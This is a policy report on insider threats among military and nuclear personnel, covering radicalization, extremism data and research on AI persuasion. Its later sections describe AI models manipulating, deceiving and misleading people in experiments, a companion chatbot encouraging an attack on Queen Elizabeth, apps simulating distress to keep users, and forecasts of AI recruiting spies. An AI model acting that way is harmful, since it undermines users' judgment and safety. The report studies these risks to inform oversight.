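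But the same friend said that Teixeira was not a whistleblower, and the leaks did not advance any cause. He gave the documents to online friends, not to journalists or an enemy. Prosecutors argued that he wanted to impress his peers, according to *Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in prison*. His conduct at the October briefing fits this explanation, because he was also showing people how much he knew there.

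Teixeira may have been radicalized in some of his opinions, but a desire for status seems to explain the leaks better. Among the motives described in espionage research, his was closer to ingratiation than to divided loyalties.

In 2021 prosecutors charged Private Cole Bridges with trying to give the Islamic State tactics for killing American soldiers. His online contact was working for the FBI. Bridges and Teixeira both shared military information with people they knew online, but Bridges apparently wanted American soldiers to die as a result.

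Desire for admiration and commitment to a cause call for different checks. A review of Teixeira's opinions would have raised reasonable concern about violence, but another airman with moderate politics and the same desire for admiration would have passed it. Tighter control of documents would have hindered both airmen, but it would do little about an officer who had adopted a cause and looked only at the files she needed.

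### How people are thought to radicalize

Researchers commonly sort the influences that radicalize a person into three groups. Push factors are grievances, such as a humiliating dismissal. Pull factors are what a movement offers, such as friends or a sense of purpose. Personal factors include mental illness and a taste for risk. Online networks can supply push and pull factors at any hour, and in a few cases chatbots have encouraged people who were considering violence.

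Earlier models put these influences in a fixed order. The psychologist Fathali Moghaddam's *The Staircase to Terrorism* (2005) compares radicalization to climbing a building, from a sense of unfairness on the ground floor, through anger at a chosen enemy and commitment to a group, to violence at the top. Fewer people reach each higher floor. In 2007 two New York police analysts, Mitchell Silber and Arvin Bhatt, proposed that jihadists pass through four stages, from ordinary life to preparation for an attack.

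A commander could use a staircase model of radicalization to look for people on the lower floors, but researchers build these models mostly by working backward from people who became violent. Many others felt the same anger or joined the same groups and went no further. Some people skip floors, and others join because of a friend or for excitement and adopt the beliefs later. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko therefore treat radical opinion and radical action as two separate pyramids, since a person can be high on one and low on the other. The two pyramids seem to fit Teixeira's opinions and leaks better than a staircase does.

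Military cases also follow more than one path. *Radicalization in the Ranks* (Jensen, Kane et al., 2024), a study of extremist offenders, found that those still serving were likely to have joined extremist cliques with other service members. Veterans more often had failed relationships, unemployment, criminal records or post-traumatic stress. A checklist based on the veterans' problems would miss many of the offenders still serving. Cliques are also especially awkward for a program that relies on peers to report one another.

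*Prohibited Extremist Activities in the U.S. Department of Defense* (Levine, Adams et al., 2023) concluded that no single profile describes a person who is ready for violence. Many of the factors that make people susceptible to radicalization also contribute to suicide and other kinds of violence, so a checklist would be a very poor test for extremism. If 100 of 2 million service members were dangerous extremists, a checklist that flagged 90 of them and wrongly flagged only 5% of everyone else would flag about 100,000 people. Roughly one in 1,100 of those flagged would be a dangerous extremist.

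The list could still be useful if flagged people were offered help, since many of the 100,000 might need it. Jensen and colleagues recommend responses other than punishment, partly because these would make coworkers more willing to report. Three people protected Teixeira from an overreaction, which is a good reason to follow that advice.

### What friends and colleagues noticed

People who turn to political violence are often less discreet than spies. In *Bombing Alone* (2014), Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert examined 119 people who had planned or carried out terrorist acts alone or in very small cells. In 79% of cases, other people knew of the person's extremist ideology, and in 64% the person had told family or friends that they intended to act. By comparison, people reported a marked change in behavior for only 29 of the 209 spies in the American espionage cases.

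The two figures measure slightly different things. Knowing that a friend holds extreme views is easier than noticing that he has changed, and witnesses remember more after an attack. The study also includes only people who went as far as plotting, so it cannot show how many others said similar things and did nothing. Still, it suggests that friends are a better source of warning about extremism than about espionage, because converts often want to persuade people and spies have good reason to keep quiet.

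Major Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist with a security clearance, killed 13 people and wounded 32 at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. His colleagues had seen his views changing for years. In *A Ticking Time Bomb* (2011), a Senate committee's leaders reported that two fellow officers had used that phrase to describe him, yet his superiors praised his work and promoted him. The FBI had also seen emails he sent to the radical preacher Anwar al-Awlaki, who seldom replied, but nobody with authority considered all this evidence together.

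Many service members are unsure what they are supposed to report. POGO's *Army struggling to spot and report extremism, audit shows* describes an Army audit in which participants in 11 of 27 focus groups found the official definition of extremism too long or confusing. One participant asked where the line was between racism and extremism.

Some people did report extremist activity. The Associated Press obtained a Pentagon memo about researchers who searched two decades of incident reports on people with security clearances and found hundreds of reports of white supremacist, anti-government or other extremist activity. The Pentagon could have used this method to see where such reports were accumulating, but it was not doing so when the Associated Press described the method in 2024, and the memo had never reached the head of the Pentagon's own working group on extremism.

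### How many extremists serve

After the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a study of extremism in the military. Levine and colleagues carried it out at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organization, and estimated fewer than 100 substantiated cases a year among more than 2 million service members, or less than one per 20,000. Most seemed to involve symbols, offensive speech or unsuitable associates, not violence.

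The team also searched 5,803 opinions of military appeals courts from 2011 to 2021 and found ten that involved extremist activity. One was the case of Chelsea Manning, the soldier who gave classified documents to WikiLeaks, which the researchers counted as arguably a form of subversion. The search left out minor offenses, most plea bargains and everyone a commander simply dismissed.

The researchers' most disputed finding was that violent extremists were no more common in the military than in the country as a whole. They based it partly on the prosecutions that followed the Capitol attack. By January 2022 federal prosecutors had charged 704 people, including seven or eight who were serving at the time. If servicemen had taken part at the same rate as other men of similar ages, the researchers would have expected 11 to 14 of them to be charged.

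Smith and Dearen (2024) pointed out in *AP finds that a Pentagon-funded study on extremism in the military relied…* that these figures were almost two years old when the Pentagon released the study. By then the number of people with military backgrounds arrested over the attack had risen from 82 to 209. Michael Jensen of the University of Maryland also objected to using the attack as a measure, because most active-duty troops could not have gone even if they had wanted to. One serviceman stationed in Germany wrote that he would otherwise have joined his cousin at the attack.

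The Institute for Defense Analyses replied in a *Clarification Regarding Report on ‘Prohibited Extremist Activities’* that it had finished its fieldwork in March 2022 and used the best data then available. The two sides disagree about whether the institute followed up on an offer of newer data. Jensen's objection to the Capitol figures is more serious for estimates about serving troops, because newer arrest data would not resolve it.

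Jensen and his colleagues at START, the university's terrorism research center, keep their own database, which lists 730 people with military backgrounds who committed extremist crimes between 1990 and 2023, 231 of them in connection with the Capitol attack. Only 116 were still serving, an average of three to four a year. The yearly number of offenders with military backgrounds rose from about 7 before 2011 to about 45 afterward, or 27 without the Capitol cases.

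People with military backgrounds made up 14.7% of extremist offenders, roughly twice their share of American adults. But most extremist offenders are men, as are most people with military experience. Levine and colleagues estimated that about 15% of American men have served, so much of the difference may disappear in a comparison with men alone. The same problem affects the Associated Press's figure for active-duty members, who made up 3.2% of extremist cases from 2017 to 2022 but less than 1% of adults. A proper comparison would adjust for age as well as sex.

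The START database relies on public records of crimes, so it omits people whom the military quietly discharged for extremism. It would also omit an officer who had adopted a dangerous belief but not yet acted on it. Neither source gives separate figures for the nuclear forces, and with so few cases a separate rate would mean little.

The danger is not negligible, even though the numbers are small. START's *Mass Casualty Extremist Offenders with Military Background* (2023) reports that extremist offenders who had served were 2.41 times as likely as other extremist offenders to be involved in plotting or carrying out an attack that would kill or injure at least four people. Most such plots failed. Nearly four-fifths of these offenders had left the military, but one active-duty Air Force sergeant murdered a federal security officer and a sheriff's deputy in California in 2020. A rate that would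 be trivial in an ordinary workplace is harder to accept among people who guard or operate nuclear weapons, because the harm one person could do depends much more on his access than on how many others share his views.

### Rules on extremism and online speech

The American military tries to regulate conduct rather than belief, whereas Pakistan's nuclear screeners ask directly about religion and politics. In December 2021 the Pentagon defined prohibited extremist activity to include using or advocating unlawful violence for political, religious or ideological goals. Yousef (2021) reported in *Defense officials announce new rules to counter extremism within the U.S. military* that membership in an extremist group was still legal, but active participation was not. Liking or sharing a post counted as participation if the person meant to promote extremism. Service members did not break the rules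 by only reading such material or privately coming to agree with it.

The Army went further in June 2024, requiring continued training and giving commanders more precise instructions (Wentling, 2024, *Army imposes stricter rules for addressing extremism among troops*). The policy changed direction after that year's election. Pete Hegseth, President Trump's choice for defense secretary, had called the anti-extremism effort a "purge" (Wentling, 2024, *Advocates fear dismantling of DOD’s extremism prevention, DEI programs*). Another National Guard member had earlier flagged Hegseth as a possible insider threat because of a tattoo.

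In March 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general halted a review of the military's work against extremism. *Pentagon watchdog halts review of military efforts* (2025) quotes a spokeswoman as saying that the subject fell under diversity programs, which the administration had banned. Later that year the U.S. Army (2025) rescinded its 2024 directive and issued a new one. The Pentagon's basic instruction stayed in force, in a version from June 2025. Congress still requires an annual report on extremist and gang activity, and the DoD Inspector General was still responsible for it in January 2026.

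Critics of the earlier rules feared that commanders would punish lawful opinion. Levine and colleagues found widespread confusion about the definitions and warned that if troops felt targeted for their views, the resulting division could do more harm than the radicalization of a few. They advised commanders to try counseling before punishment where no obvious crime had occurred. Critics of the study, including Heidi Beirich of the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism, thought it gave politicians an excuse to ignore a serious threat.

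The worry about lawful opinion applies to both parties. In September 2025, after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, Hegseth's Pentagon looked for service members who had mocked or celebrated the killing online, and suspended some of them. The Army's new directive also references an executive order with the phrase "gender ideology extremism" in its title. The reference may affect only the directive's wording, but it shows how easily the label "extremism" can move from one set of opinions to another. A nuclear officer who expects the definition to change with each administration has reason to keep all her political doubts to herself.

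Since 2016, clearance investigators have been allowed to look at public social media posts, but they may not demand passwords or send friend requests to see private ones. Teixeira's group was invitation-only, so investigators who followed these rules would have seen very little of what he said there. Levine and colleagues urged great caution about wider screening, because the technology was unreliable and intrusive surveillance could alienate much of the force.

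## What conversation with an AI has been shown to change

Jack Teixeira's online friends could tell reporters afterward what he had said to them, but a private conversation with a chatbot has no human witness. The best evidence about the effects of such conversations therefore comes from experiments on volunteers. Researchers have shown that an AI can shift people's opinions, talk them out of correct answers, and make them a little sad to say goodbye, but nobody has shown that an AI can make a loyal person betray a trust.

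### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026. The analysis covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were talking to a human or a machine. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

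In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group talked with an AI about a nonpolitical topic, so the researchers could subtract any change not caused by persuasion.

A shift of one percentage point means that a group's average moved by one point on this scale. If people start at an average of 40 and the AI's effect is 13 points, they end at an average of about 53. This does not mean that 13% of them changed sides, because many small movements or a few large ones could produce the same average. The researchers counted changes of side separately. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

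The table shows each human group's effect and the AI's lead over it, both in percentage points.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

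The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still shifted people's views about one and a half times as far as the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then returned for eight hours of coaching, where they could practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance.

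The AI lost its lead only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' speed and length, which left it tied with the coached group. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under those limits, the number of checkable factual claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims persuaded more, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants were very poor at telling which partners had made things up.

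The AI's advantage therefore seems to come more from the quantity of its arguments than from special insight into the listener. The slowed AI's tie with trained champions is only partly reassuring, because an AI could talk to far more people than they could. But long, instant replies strongly suggest that the writer is a machine, so Captain Pell, the invented command-post officer, would have reason to be suspicious if a supposed friend sent them. The full advantage may apply mainly when she knows she is talking to a chatbot.

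The fourth experiment involved money, because people can change a survey answer without giving anything up. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. On average, people who talked to the canvassers gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group. The AI clearly influenced behavior, though the cause was popular and the sacrifice was tiny.

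Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders detectably affected a new decision about donating. One conversation has little lasting effect, but an officer who talks to a chatbot every evening has hundreds of conversations a year. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

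### An adviser that is always wrong

Repeated contact could also protect people by teaching them which advisers to distrust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first three experiments the adviser was an AI, usually OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for an assigned answer whether or not it was true. The researchers varied how often the adviser was right in the first four conversations. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant adopted its answer.

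In the first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. An adviser that had always been right persuaded 95% of them in the fifth conversation, and one that had always been wrong persuaded 61%. In the second experiment, which gave no such feedback, the adviser's record made no difference, and the rates were 90% and 89%. These rates are very high partly because each participant had felt unsure about the fifth question.

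For the fifth conversation in the third experiment, the researchers picked a question that the participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and had the adviser argue for the wrong answer. Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong every time still persuaded 48% of participants. An adviser that had previously been right persuaded 38%, but the difference could be chance. With feedback, the adviser that had always been wrong persuaded only 21%.

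Much of the effect came from the conversation itself. When the adviser named an answer without discussing it, and participants got no feedback, fewer than 20% adopted it. The fourth experiment compared a newer model, GPT-5, with human advisers, and everyone got feedback. The AI won agreement in 83% of conversations and the humans in 65%.

Participants had some ability to recognize bad arguments. In the third experiment's early conversations, those without feedback accepted true answers much more often than false ones, yet they later trusted a bad adviser as much as a good one. They also had trouble telling an honest mistake from an instruction to mislead. This matters for a system that depends on people reporting their own contacts, because an officer who thinks a chatbot just made a mistake has little reason to report it.

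An intelligence analyst often works in something like the no-feedback condition. She might judge that a foreign leader would back down in a certain kind of crisis. If that crisis never happens, she may never find out whether she was right, and neither she nor her superiors will have an outcome by which to judge the AI assistant that helped her.

But an analyst differs from the participants. In the first three experiments they were students, who earned nothing extra for correct answers, could not look anything up, and in the first experiment talked for little more than a minute per question. An analyst can compare an assistant's account with intelligence from other sources, and colleagues can challenge her draft. She also knows her subject far better than most students know physics. Some of her predictions prove right or wrong within weeks, so she would soon notice if an assistant was wrong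 about everything.

An assistant would be more dangerous if it were right about everything an officer could check and wrong about one thing she could not. In a simple version of this in the third experiment, participants saw the adviser be right four times in a row, and it then talked 67% of them out of a correct answer they had been sure of. Feedback made people more vulnerable to an adviser with a good record, although it protected them when the record was bad.

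### Manipulation under instruction

The advisers in these experiments mostly used arguments, some of them false. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, studied manipulation, which Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting fear or guilt. They recruited 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India to consider a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement. A third of the participants read cards that favored one side. The others talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of persuading them. One version had instructions to use manipulative tactics, and the other had instructions not to deceive.

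The researchers checked the policy conversations for eight kinds of manipulative language. They found at least one kind in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the model that had only the hidden goal. In other tests, models have also occasionally deceived real people without being told to.

More manipulation did not reliably bring more success. In the policy conversations, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did, and the two versions did not differ significantly. In the other two subjects, the version told to manipulate did better on some measures. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, perhaps because they put people off or because the model used them on people who were already resisting. A security officer who searched chat records for such appeals would therefore miss many of the conversations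 that changed someone's mind.

The AI had its strongest effects on investment choices and its weakest on health. Participants in India responded differently from those in the two Western countries on most measures, so results from British or American volunteers may poorly predict how officers in India or Pakistan would respond. The study did not cover companionship or romance, which have been important in espionage.

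### Attachment to AI companions

A person who feels attached to a chatbot may listen to it for reasons that have little to do with its arguments. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted one model's internal activity to make five versions, from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking, and randomly assigned each participant to one. Random assignment can show whether the AI's manner caused a difference, which surveys of people who choose to use companion apps cannot.

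At first, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Participants grew more attached even as they enjoyed the conversations less. Sadness at the end of a conversation was about 6 points higher with the warm versions, and it rose over the month, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. They felt less understood over time, and their psychological and social health did not measurably improve.

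These effects were modest, but they came from only a few minutes a day with an assigned partner. Participants also felt comfortable telling the AI personal things, even when its manner was cold. In the year before the experiment, a third of them had used AI for company or emotional support, mostly through general-purpose chatbots, so a rule against companion apps would miss most of this use.

Studies of companion users describe much stronger attachments. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that these programs inspire unusually strong attachment because they are always available and never judge. He adds that some simulate distress, so that a user who tries to leave feels she is abandoning someone who needs her. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) gives examples from users' accounts, including a companion that kept asking a woman to reassure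 it of her love. When another user's parents did not want her to go to a concert, her companion suggested that they might not understand how much it meant to her. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a user was sad to be confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else."

Such accounts show that dependence happens, but not how often. They also concern products designed to keep customers, not to obtain secrets or change loyalties. Still, ordinary companion apps already build the kind of attachment that grooming depends on, even though they have no hostile purpose.

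Officers have a particular reason to confide in software. *Chatbot Honeypot*, a 2023 opinion article in Scientific American, warned that people with clearances might find AI companions especially attractive because they cannot discuss their work or its strain with their families, and that they might let secrets slip. It acknowledged that there was no sign that the most popular apps were exploiting users this way.

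### The crossbow at Windsor Castle

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and said he was there to kill the Queen. In the preceding weeks he had talked at length with Sarai, an AI companion he had created on the app Replika. He received a nine-year sentence, as Melley (2023) reported in *UK man encouraged by an AI chatbot to kill Queen Elizabeth II*.

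The dates in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) show that the chatbot was not the source of Chail's plan. Chail told a psychiatrist that he had conceived it in early 2021, mainly as revenge for a 1919 massacre by British forces in India. He also admitted applying to join the Grenadier Guards to get closer to his target. He was searching for information about the royal family's Christmas by September and bought the crossbow on November 9, but did not join Replika until December 2.

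The chatbot then encouraged him. When he asked whether he was mad or delusional, it replied that it did not think so. Three days before the attack, he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it said this would be all right. It also agreed that they would be united in death, which he later described as quite a big motive.

But on December 11 the chatbot had written that his purpose was to live. Chail told police that he remembered this in the castle grounds and gave himself up because of it. If he was telling the truth, the chatbot helped him toward the attack and later helped stop it. Its replies followed no consistent aim and largely agreed with whatever he said.

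Chail had also heard voices since childhood, and told doctors he thought the chatbot might be an angel. The psychiatrists disagreed about parts of his condition. The psychiatrist in charge of his care diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and thought that loneliness and depression had made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement. This is a plausible account of how the chatbot contributed, but nobody can say whether he would have gone to Windsor without it.

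In his journal, Chail wrote that he had been lying to nearly everyone except Sarai. He told his family he was leaving to train with the Royal Marines. Unlike most lone terrorists in earlier research, who had told friends or relatives, Chail confided in a program that alerted nobody.

Journalists and clinicians have since described other users whose delusions appeared or grew worse during long conversations with chatbots. These reports justify concern, especially when a chatbot agrees with beliefs that a friend would question. They cannot show how often chatbots cause delusions, because a person who is becoming ill may also withdraw from other people and spend more time with a chatbot. An experiment that tried to make people delusional would be unethical, so firmer evidence will probably have to come from following many users over time.

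### From volunteers to officers

None of these experiments tested people who had passed a reliability screening. The participants were mostly paid strangers or students, and nearly all talked to the AI for minutes rather than months. They changed their opinions on policy, their answers to puzzles, or what they did with a small bonus. An officer who breaks an oath risks prison, her career and the respect of her colleagues. She also has training and colleagues that the participants lacked, although training did not stop some people in known espionage cases.

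The results are most relevant to deception, because an officer might accept a false statement about an adversary much as the students accepted false statements about physics. They are less relevant to radicalization, which would require opinions to keep moving in one direction for months, but most of the measured change faded. They offer very little evidence about recruitment, since no participant had to choose between the AI and a serious duty.

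The experiments also tested models weaker than those now available. Newer models may be more persuasive, but it is hard to say by how much. The AI in the debating study already wrote faster than anyone can read, so extra speed alone would make it little more persuasive, though choosing its arguments better might help more.

### AI as a recruiter

Intelligence writers have begun to discuss how AI could help recruit spies. Thomas Mulligan, a former CIA officer now at RAND, gives his own opinions in *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal. He writes that AI already rivals human persuasion in limited settings, and suggests that intelligence officers use it as they would a colleague, to think through a meeting with a source beforehand. But he expects human spying to become more valuable. As machines get better at persuasion, he argues, people will have good reason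 to put less trust in anything they do not hear in person.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, expects AI to do much more of the work of recruiting spies. Its 2025 forecast, *The Digital Case Officer*, describes systems that could hold hundreds of long conversations with possible recruits at once, each under an invented identity. SCSP expects China, Russia, North Korea and Iran to use such tools to look for recruits among American personnel. It wants American agencies to adopt them too, as long as a person makes the final decision to recruit anyone.

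SCSP is less consistent about whether an AI could complete a recruitment. It states that an algorithm cannot build the trust needed to persuade someone to betray a country, but elsewhere it imagines an AI making friendly small talk for months until it gains the person's trust. It also warns that a recruit who discovered he had risked his life for a machine might feel betrayed and stop cooperating.

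The experiments support the prediction about scale better than the prediction about trust. One AI program can clearly argue with thousands of people, and some users become attached to such programs. But nobody has publicly tested whether the attachment would last if the program asked the user to commit a crime. David Slater's case suggests that the bond may not need to be as deep as SCSP assumes.

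## Whether tests can show who is easily manipulated

The persuasion experiments mostly report averages, which do not show that some people changed their minds while others were not persuaded at all. If the same people were persuaded every time, a nuclear force could in principle identify them before certifying anyone.

To identify officers who are easily manipulated, a screening program would need a test of susceptibility, meaning how easily a person is moved by persuasion or manipulation compared with others. Susceptibility is different from mental disorder, which a clinician diagnoses, and from general personality, the ordinary ways in which healthy people differ. Psychologists often describe personality by the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A man with a paranoid disorder might be unfit for nuclear duty yet very hard for a stranger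 to befriend, while a healthy, conscientious officer might too readily believe what a courteous stranger told her.

American nuclear screening looks mainly for disorder, and commanders also judge a few personality traits informally. Neither the PRP nor the HRP measures susceptibility.

### What questionnaires predicted

In their first three experiments, Jones and colleagues gave the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale to students who had discussed physics and logic with an AI adviser. The scale is a questionnaire on ten traits that earlier research had linked to being persuaded. Within each experiment, scores were only weakly and inconsistently related to who changed their answers. When the researchers pooled all three, the adviser's chance of success rose by 3.9 percentage points with each standard deviation increase in the score.

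About one person in six scores more than a standard deviation above the average on a typical test. Suppose an adviser persuades 60% of people with average scores. It would then persuade about 64% of people one standard deviation above the average and 56% of people one standard deviation below. A screener who rejected the high scorers would turn away many people who would have resisted and accept many who would have given in.

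Most of the relation came from one trait, need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking. Each additional standard deviation of this trait lowered the adviser's chance of success by 3.9 points. It was the only trait whose effect remained statistically significant after correcting for the ten traits tested, and this was clear only for changes in confidence, not for changes of answer. Students who liked advertising or acted without much forethought also seemed slightly easier to persuade, but chance could explain those results.

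Even these small effects may not carry over to a nuclear base. The students completed the questionnaire after their conversations, so having just changed their minds may have affected their answers. They also had no reason to lie, whereas a lieutenant who wanted a missile post would quickly see that he should claim to enjoy hard thinking. And a person who does enjoy it may be more willing to spend her evenings arguing with a chatbot. The experiments could not have shown this, because they required every participant to have the conversations.

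Students who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability gave more correct answers at first, but they were no harder to talk out of those answers. Only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced," so the result is weak evidence about an analyst who has studied one country's missiles for twenty years.

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) looked at general personality in *Personalized to Persuade*. They asked 407 British adults to imagine a city threatened by floods, where experts had recommended setting money aside for the risks of a new barrier. Participants approved or rejected the budget, talked to an AI that argued against the experts, and decided again. Between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget then rejected it.

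None of the Big Five traits predicted how far a participant's confidence in the experts fell. Agreeable people were slightly less likely to follow the AI in their final decision, perhaps because they preferred to stay with the experts. A screener who assumed that agreeable people are easy to manipulate would therefore have removed some of the participants who were most resistant to the AI. People who said they knew a lot about AI trusted its competence less but followed it more. The study measured personality with only ten questions, and participants had nothing at stake because the city was imaginary, so a longer test or a more serious decision might reveal effects that the study missed.

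Hackenburg and colleagues divided thousands of participants by 14 characteristics into 49 groups, and the AI beat human persuaders by a statistically significant margin in 45 of them. These results measure the AI's lead over humans, so they don't show which groups are easiest to persuade. For example, an AI might move a stubborn group by 8 points and a pliable group by 20, while a human might move them by 2 and 14. The AI's lead would be 6 points in both groups, although the second is far easier to persuade.

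Only two of the 14 characteristics clearly changed the lead. It was larger among people who were initially less favorable to the proposal, and somewhat larger among those who knew less about the issue, but neither finding shows which people an AI persuades most.

Other researchers have asked whether a message works better when it fits the listener's personality. The 2025 paper *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* describes research in which AI-written political advertisements were more persuasive when matched to the reader's personality, though the effect on any individual was small. Yazan and colleagues cite conflicting results on all kinds of tailoring, including a study of 77,000 people in which it did not help. Where matching does work, it suggests that different people respond to different approaches, which makes it harder to rank everyone on a single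 scale of manipulability.

### Ten people in ten thousand

Suppose a much better test existed and was given to a force of 10,000, roughly the size of the PRP, in which 10 people would in time be led to betray their trust. That rate of one in 1,000 is generous, because the known American spies of 1985 amounted to about one in 120,000 people with Defense Department clearances.

Let the test catch 80% of the people sought and wrongly flag 10% of everyone else. It finds 8 of the 10. It also flags 999 of the other 9,990. Of the 1,007 people flagged, fewer than 1 in 100 is a true case:

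8 ÷ (8 + 999) = 0.8%

If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of true cases that the test catches, and *f* the share of other people it wrongly flags, then the chance that a flagged person is a true case is *bs* ÷ (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*). When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless *f* is tiny too. Suppose 10 of 10,000 people are true cases and the test catches 8 of them. For half of the flagged people to be true cases, the test could wrongly flag only 8 of the other 9,990, or fewer than one in a thousand.

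The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which focused on screening at the Energy Department, reached the same conclusion about lie detectors. It also used an example with 10 spies among 10,000 employees, and assumed the polygraph was more accurate than the review committee thought it could be in practice. The table compares the test described above with two versions of the polygraph test, one set to catch most spies and the other to avoid flagging loyal employees.

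| Test | True cases caught, of 10 | Others flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a true case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined susceptibility test | 8 | 999 | 1 in 126 |
| Polygraph set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 1 in 201 |
| Polygraph set to spare loyal employees | 2 | 39 | About 1 in 21 |

The committee found that the base rate matters far more than the test's accuracy or the threshold for calling a result suspicious. A polygraph can therefore be useful in a criminal investigation, where perhaps half of the suspects are guilty, but be a poor way to screen a loyal workforce. The committee concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. Congress then told the Energy Department to revamp its polygraph program in light of the review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*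 (2009).

Testing officers for susceptibility would be harder than using a polygraph to detect spies. A spy has already done something and knows it, whereas a persuadable officer may have done nothing and may never meet anyone who tries to exploit her. Even a perfect measure of susceptibility would predict betrayal poorly, because most persuadable people would stay loyal all their lives. In some of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the adviser persuaded most participants. If officers are similar, excluding everyone who could be persuaded of something false would leave few people in the force.

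Testing twice would help if the two tests misclassified different people. In that case, a second test of the same quality, given to the 1,007 people flagged, would catch about 6 of the 8 true cases and wrongly flag about 100 others, raising the share of true cases among those flagged to roughly 1 in 17. But two questionnaires about persuasion would probably misclassify the same people. The National Research Council saw good theoretical reasons to combine different screening methods, but found no serious studies of whether doing so worked.

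### Predicting violence in the Army

In work on a similar problem, researchers at Harvard Medical School used a large collection of Army personnel records to predict which soldiers would commit violent crimes. Route Fifty's *Can big data predict violent behavior?* (2015) reported that the 5% of soldiers with the highest predicted risk committed about a third of the violent crimes between 2004 and 2009, and half of those in data from 2011 to 2013.

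This is an impressive result for a statistical model, since a random 5% of soldiers would be expected to commit only 5% of the crimes, but it is less useful to a commander who has to decide about one soldier. *Predicting Violent Behavior: Collectively vs. Individually*, a paper on the National Academies' website, works through the same figures. The model flagged 48,752 soldiers in the first period, and 46,732 of them, or 96%, committed no violent crime. It also missed 3,751 of the 5,771 who did. The later data covered 43,248 people, only 16 of whom committed a violent crime. Eight of those 16 were among the roughly 2,160 people in the top 5%, so about one in 270 of the people flagged committed a violent crime.

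Violence is easier to study than manipulation because it leaves victims and court records. Researchers have no comparable set of records on officers who were manipulated, and they would need one to build or check a model that predicts who is easily manipulated.

After Major Nidal Hasan's attack at Fort Hood, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, studied whether violent behavior could be predicted. *Predicting Violent Behavior* concluded that there was "no effective formula" for doing so. The Pentagon had told commanders after the attack to use the security clearance guidelines as a temporary list of warning signs, but the board found little or no relationship between those guidelines and planned violence. This suggests that a list made for one danger may not work for another. A summary by the Federation of American Scientists (2012) quotes the board's finding that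 false positives and false negatives in biological tests were "very high" even for indicators of severe personality disorders and addiction.

### When a flag leads only to a conversation

Supporters of testing can reply that nobody has to lose a job over a score. A doctor who gets a worrying result from a cheap test orders a better one, and a commander could likewise use a weak test to decide whom to talk to or train. Interviewing the 1,007 people flagged in the example would take about a tenth of the time needed to interview all 10,000, and would still reach 8 of the 10 people the test is meant to find.

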